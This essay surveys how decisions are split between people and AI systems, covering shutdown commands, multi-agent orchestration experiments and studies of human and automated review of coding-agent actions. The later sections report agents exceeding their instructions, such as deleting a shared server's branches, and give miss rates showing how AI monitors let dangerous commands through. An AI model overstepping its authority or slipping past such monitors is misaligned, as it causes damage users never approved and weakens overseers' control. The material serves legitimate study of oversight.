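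This argument supports a right to stop the machine more strongly than a right to replace its decisions, because people often make decisions worse when they override them, as most of the bail judges did. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar distinction by treating the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. The machine should neither block nor trigger the command, and should otherwise work as usual.

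Waymo's rule for remote assistance favours the local controller by letting the car reject a remote agent's advice. This makes sense because the car's readings are more recent, the connection may be slow or fail, and a distant person may not see a cyclist who has just moved in front of the car. But when the car in Austin asked about the school bus, it accepted the agent's wrong answer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the car had formal authority but the agent had real authority.

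An alternative for such cases is to let either side stop the car and require both to agree before it moves. Suppose the car alone would miss one active school bus in 100 and the agent would miss one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they would both miss only one bus in 1,000. If each also stops needlessly one time in 20, the car would stop needlessly about one time in ten, which is reasonable near a school bus.

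That rule depends on there being a safe way to stop. It would work badly in a power cut like San Francisco's, and it can't work at all for two aircraft about to collide, because carrying on is the most dangerous choice. Pilots instead need a fixed order of priority that is the same in both cockpits.

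## How do teams of AI agents divide decisions with people?

AI agents are language models that can act, for example by running commands or editing files, and many of them now work in hierarchies. Suppose a developer asks for a new payment page. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the job into parts and gives each part to a worker agent, or subagent. The workers report back, and the orchestrator combines their results. The developer approves some actions and answers questions. According to Cursor, which makes a coding tool, 81 per cent of its heaviest users used subagents on 29 June 2026, compared with 15 per cent of users in the middle band.

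| Level | What it usually sees | What it decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker agent | its instructions, the files it opens, the results of its own commands | how to do its part |
| Orchestrator | the request, its plan, the workers' reports | who does what, and whether a result is good enough |
| Person | the messages on the screen, the actions that need approval | what the goal is, and whether an action may go ahead |

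*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) describes the orchestrator as the agent that keeps the global state and hands out tasks. However, much of that state comes from the workers' reports. *DynaHMRC* (2026), a paper on robot teams, notes that a central planner works from a compressed picture, in which a failed grasp or a blocked route may be missing or out of date. As in Findeisen's water network, the top level has a wider but less detailed view. The person also knows what they meant by the request, which no agent can observe directly.

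A worker agent may be unable to tell whether the user wanted its task done, because the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message and makes every task look authorised. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, handles this. A separate model checks each task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the model can still distinguish what the user asked for from what the orchestrator added. The model also reviews the worker's actions before the results go back to the orchestrator, in case something the worker read has misled it.

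### Do the workers need an orchestrator?

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced the orchestrator with a shared log and a task queue. Any agent could take a task, publish a finding or a failed attempt, and see what the others were doing. They compared this system with the standard coding agents from OpenAI (Codex) and Anthropic (Claude Code) on ten long programming tasks. The table gives accuracy and cost per task.

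| Set-up | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard agent | 71.7%, $9.01 | 81.7%, $20.31 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 71.7%, $25.80 | 80.0%, $30.88 |
| Two agents with a shared log | 85.0%, $13.65 | 93.3%, $17.91 |

Adding subagents raised the cost without improving accuracy. Subagents that had no information about each other repeated parts of the same investigation, and the orchestrator added rounds of testing and review. In one task with four Claude agents, the orchestrator spent 73 per cent of its time waiting for its subagents. Four agents with a shared log spent 2 per cent of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster.

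This comparison removes the orchestrator and lets the workers see more information at the same time. The extra information probably mattered, because when Mao and colleagues removed any one of the coordination mechanisms, two agents were only about as fast as one. But accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points with four agents instead of two, partly because a defect in one shared result could end up in several agents' solutions.

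In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a program split each request into parts and sent each part either to a central planner or to agents that decided among themselves who would do what. The paper compared 15 settings, all with the same model and the same five agents. In five of six tests, some mixed setting had a higher average accuracy than sending everything to the planner or everything to the agents. But 13 of the 15 settings were mixed, so if all 15 were equally good, a mixed one would still come first by chance in about five of six tests.

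### A manager that can send work back

Many systems let a manager agent reject a worker's output and demand a revision. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether this improves the work. Teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. Two teams reported on each laptop, one with a manager that could send work back up to twice and one with a manager that could only comment. The agents ran on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and for each laptop, a given role used the same model in both teams.

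The same five models then scored the reports from 1 to 5. Teams whose manager could only comment scored slightly higher than teams whose manager could send work back, with 4.72 against 4.62 for usefulness (p = 0.009) and a difference of about 0.09 for clarity (p = 0.030). The latter teams also processed 51.5 per cent more text and took about a third longer.

The revisions seem to have caused the difference. The first drafts from the two kinds of team were statistically indistinguishable. A writer that had to revise typically kept 88 per cent of the draft and added qualifications. The final reports contained 5.03 hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words, compared with 3.30 in the other teams' reports. In the 11 runs where the manager never used its power, the reports scored slightly higher than their counterparts, but 11 pairs are too few to establish a difference.

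The manager had little to contribute, because all five agents read the same shared record. V, as used earlier for people who correct a formula, was close to zero, so corrections could do little except add noise. There were also few factual mistakes to catch, since 85 of the 86 reports restated every listed specification correctly. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should demand revisions only when it can verify something, for example after a failed fact check, but they did not test that rule.

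The experiment changed what the manager reviewed as well as what it could do. A manager that could send work back reviewed the whole record after every step, while one that could only comment reviewed just the latest output. The two changes together did not improve results on any measure, but the experiment can't separate their effects. It is also unclear whether people would notice the difference in quality. Two people compared reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written them. One preferred the comment-only team's report in 14 of 20 cases, the other in 7 of 19.

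### Silo-Bench

An orchestrator is most useful when each worker holds facts that the others lack, but somebody then has to combine those facts. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for a problem among 2 to 100 agents, which could exchange messages or share files. The 30 tasks ranged from finding the largest of many numbers to sorting them all. For comparison, a single agent received all the data. The table gives the success rates of one of the three models, GPT-OSS-120B, on the tasks that need the least and the most communication.

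| Number of agents | Easiest tasks: one agent with all the data | Easiest tasks: team | Hardest tasks: one agent with all the data | Hardest tasks: team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |

The amount of data grew with team size, so the single agent also did worse further down the table. The best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9 per cent over its 540 team runs.

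The agents communicated a great deal but often failed to use what they received. Liu and colleagues examined the logs of about 300 runs. In 37 per cent of them, agents answered before they had enough information. One agent answered after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. In 30 per cent, the agents never agreed on an answer. In 29 per cent, agents that had received all the data still calculated the wrong result. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

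Teams sometimes produced a leader without being told to. When the task was to find the largest number, nearly all messages went to one agent, and this worked well. On the hardest tasks, a leader made the results worse because it received more data than it could handle. Sheridan and Hennessy's warning that a supervisor may be unable to absorb everything therefore applies to AI supervisors too.

The figures probably understate what a well-organised team could do today. The three models are well behind the current best, nobody designed an orchestrator for the teams, and Liu and colleagues scored every agent's answer, whereas an orchestrated team needs only one answer. Still, when all the data fits comfortably into one agent's input, splitting it among several agents creates a problem that a single agent doesn't have.

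### What agents lose in their messages

Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse sent. Both connectors are equally likely in each case. If each agent reports only its probability that the two match, both report 50 per cent whatever they have seen, and combining the reports still gives 50 per cent. If they report the connector types instead, anyone who receives both reports can tell whether the order was filled correctly.

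*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) uses this example to introduce experiments with small open models. In a larger version with connector type, capacity and temperature, a team that combined probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, and a team that passed on the facts got all 60. The two Qwen models in the test had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from sending probabilities instead of facts. Probabilities were enough in another task, where three sensors gave independent readings of the same machine.

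Letting the receiver ask first can help when the sender doesn't know which facts matter. In one test, one agent held a manual of 16 or 64 entries and another knew which entry it needed. Messages were limited to 64 tokens (units of text roughly the size of a short word). The team got all 100 cases right when the second agent asked for its entry, but only 74 when the first agent had to send what it could without hearing the question. With a compact code that fitted the whole manual into the message, the team did as well without asking, so the advantage of asking depended on how much the message could hold.

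Sending everything was not always enough either. When the reader received a complete manual of 1,024 entries, it answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, and it got all 25 only with a larger allowance for reasoning. An orchestrator may therefore lose facts it needs if it asks its workers for a confidence score, and may misread those facts if it asks for everything.

### When agents should see less of each other

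In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) studied agents that each pursue their own goal. They had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six games for 20 rounds each, and varied how many of the other players' past actions each agent could see, from none to all.

In one game, each of ten agents decided how much of 20 units to put into a common pool. Each unit contributed returned half a unit to every agent, so the group got back 5 units but the contributor got back only 0.5. The group did best when agents could not see each other's contributions. Agents that could see them mostly copied low ones.

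In a version where the group earned nothing unless its contributions reached a threshold, the total payoff was 23 per cent lower with full information about individual players (2,793) than with none (3,628). At intermediate levels of information, though, the payoff recovered almost to the no-information figure. More information also tended to lower the payoff in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. In the three games where each agent's interests roughly matched the group's, more information helped or made little difference.

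Blackwell's guarantee that information can't hurt applies only to a single decision maker, so these results don't contradict it. The results may not carry over to other models, since Ilami and Heydari tested only one, which is old and small. They also matter less for an orchestrator's workers, which usually share one goal, than for agents that belong to different people and compete for the same resource.

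### How people supervise coding agents

The best data on how people handle their side of this division comes from companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic attributes both differences to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

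Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13 per cent) and to get approval (11 per cent). This suggests that the agent can detect some of its own uncertainty, but doesn't show whether it asked in the right cases.

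People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of cases. So developers often have private information that their agents need. Claude itself categorised the reasons, which may have introduced errors.

More recently, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approved 97 per cent of requests for permission. OpenAI and Cursor have published figures for AI reviewers that decide on such requests in place of people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's reviewer for Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must request permission to act outside it. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes Cursor's reviewer.

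| Who decides | What about | Share approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People using Claude Code | a single action | 97% |
| People using Claude Code | a plan for the work | 61% |
| OpenAI's AI reviewer | actions outside the sandbox | 99% |
| Cursor's AI reviewer | actions that need a judgment in context | about 96% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the companies send different actions for review. About 7 per cent of Cursor's chats in this mode interrupted the user at least once. People can also review the finished work, but often don't. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer on GitHub for 44.3 per cent of 230 contributions that agents made to established software projects in May and June 2026.

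### What a 97 per cent approval rate can mean

Suppose people receive 1,000 requests and reject 30. If exactly those 30 were bad, the agents are good and the reviewers made no mistakes. If 200 were bad, including those 30, the reviewers let 170 bad actions through. A reviewer who rejected 3 per cent of requests at random would also have a 97 per cent approval rate.

Let b be the share of requests that are bad, s the share of bad requests that people reject, and f the share of good requests that they reject. Then

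rejection rate = bs + (1 − b)f

The approval rate determines only the left-hand side. A company can find s by planting requests it knows are bad. It can estimate b and f by having experts carefully recheck a random sample of approved and rejected requests.

In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt partway through each session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline suggests that people stop reading the prompts, because an agent's good record would not make an obviously dangerous command any safer.

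However, the testers were not working on their own code, and they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in real projects, with the owners' consent, would give a better estimate of s. If real users were no better than the testers, as many as 22 per cent of requests could be bad (0.03/0.136). But it may also be that hardly any are bad and nearly all the rejections fall on harmless requests.

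Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But developers may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well people spot danger. Response times would help identify careless approvals, because nobody can read a long command carefully in half a second. A slow approval doesn't prove careful reading, though, since the person may have been away from the screen.

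### Which actions should reach a person?

The main options leave very different numbers of decisions to the person. The table combines an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible. The agents in the two sources did different work, so the comparison is rough.

| Arrangement | Decisions for the person per 10,000 actions |
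| --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 10,000 |
| Approve every action outside the sandbox | 720 |
| Approve irreversible actions only | about 80 |
| Automated review, with escalation of the remainder | 3 |

In OpenAI's snapshot, the AI reviewer denied 7 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

In principle, a person has the most control when they approve every action, but the tester study suggests that much of this control is only formal authority. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. People were also less likely to catch a command if the AI reviewer had missed it, which is another example of the problem of shared mistakes.

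Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Asking people to approve only irreversible actions lets them focus on the mistakes that are hardest to repair. This works only if those actions are recognised in advance, and an agent that mistakes a shared database for a test copy will not recognise them. A series of reversible actions can also do lasting damage, as when five moves drained a vessel in Alhazmi's plant although each had passed a safety check. Fewer prompts would not necessarily make people careful enough either, since the testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

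Automated review doesn't tire, but it does make mistakes. The software developer Willison points out that it missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10 per cent of similar but invented cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security.

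The AI reviewer's judgment depends on what information it is given. Anthropic shows its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Adding these made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went too far. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic later gave the reviewer more facts about its surroundings that bear on an action's consequences, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate on a set of simulated attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

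In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 cases, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Better information about the computer wouldn't fix this, because the reviewer didn't know what the user meant.

This suggests that automated review should handle routine risks, while the system asks the person what they intend, both when planning at the start and when an action goes beyond the plan. A few irreversible actions with severe consequences should still go to a person, whatever the AI reviewer decides. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its software also returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This is a version of Beer's timed alerts, triggered by the number of blocked actions instead of elapsed time.

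Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that escalation doesn't work if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to answer. A developer who gets a technical question after an hour away is in a similar position to Bainbridge's operators. Questions about intent are easier to answer. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project's code, and it also deleted the copies on the shared server. The user could have answered "Do you mean the shared copies too?" quickly, without knowing what the agent had been doing for the past hour.
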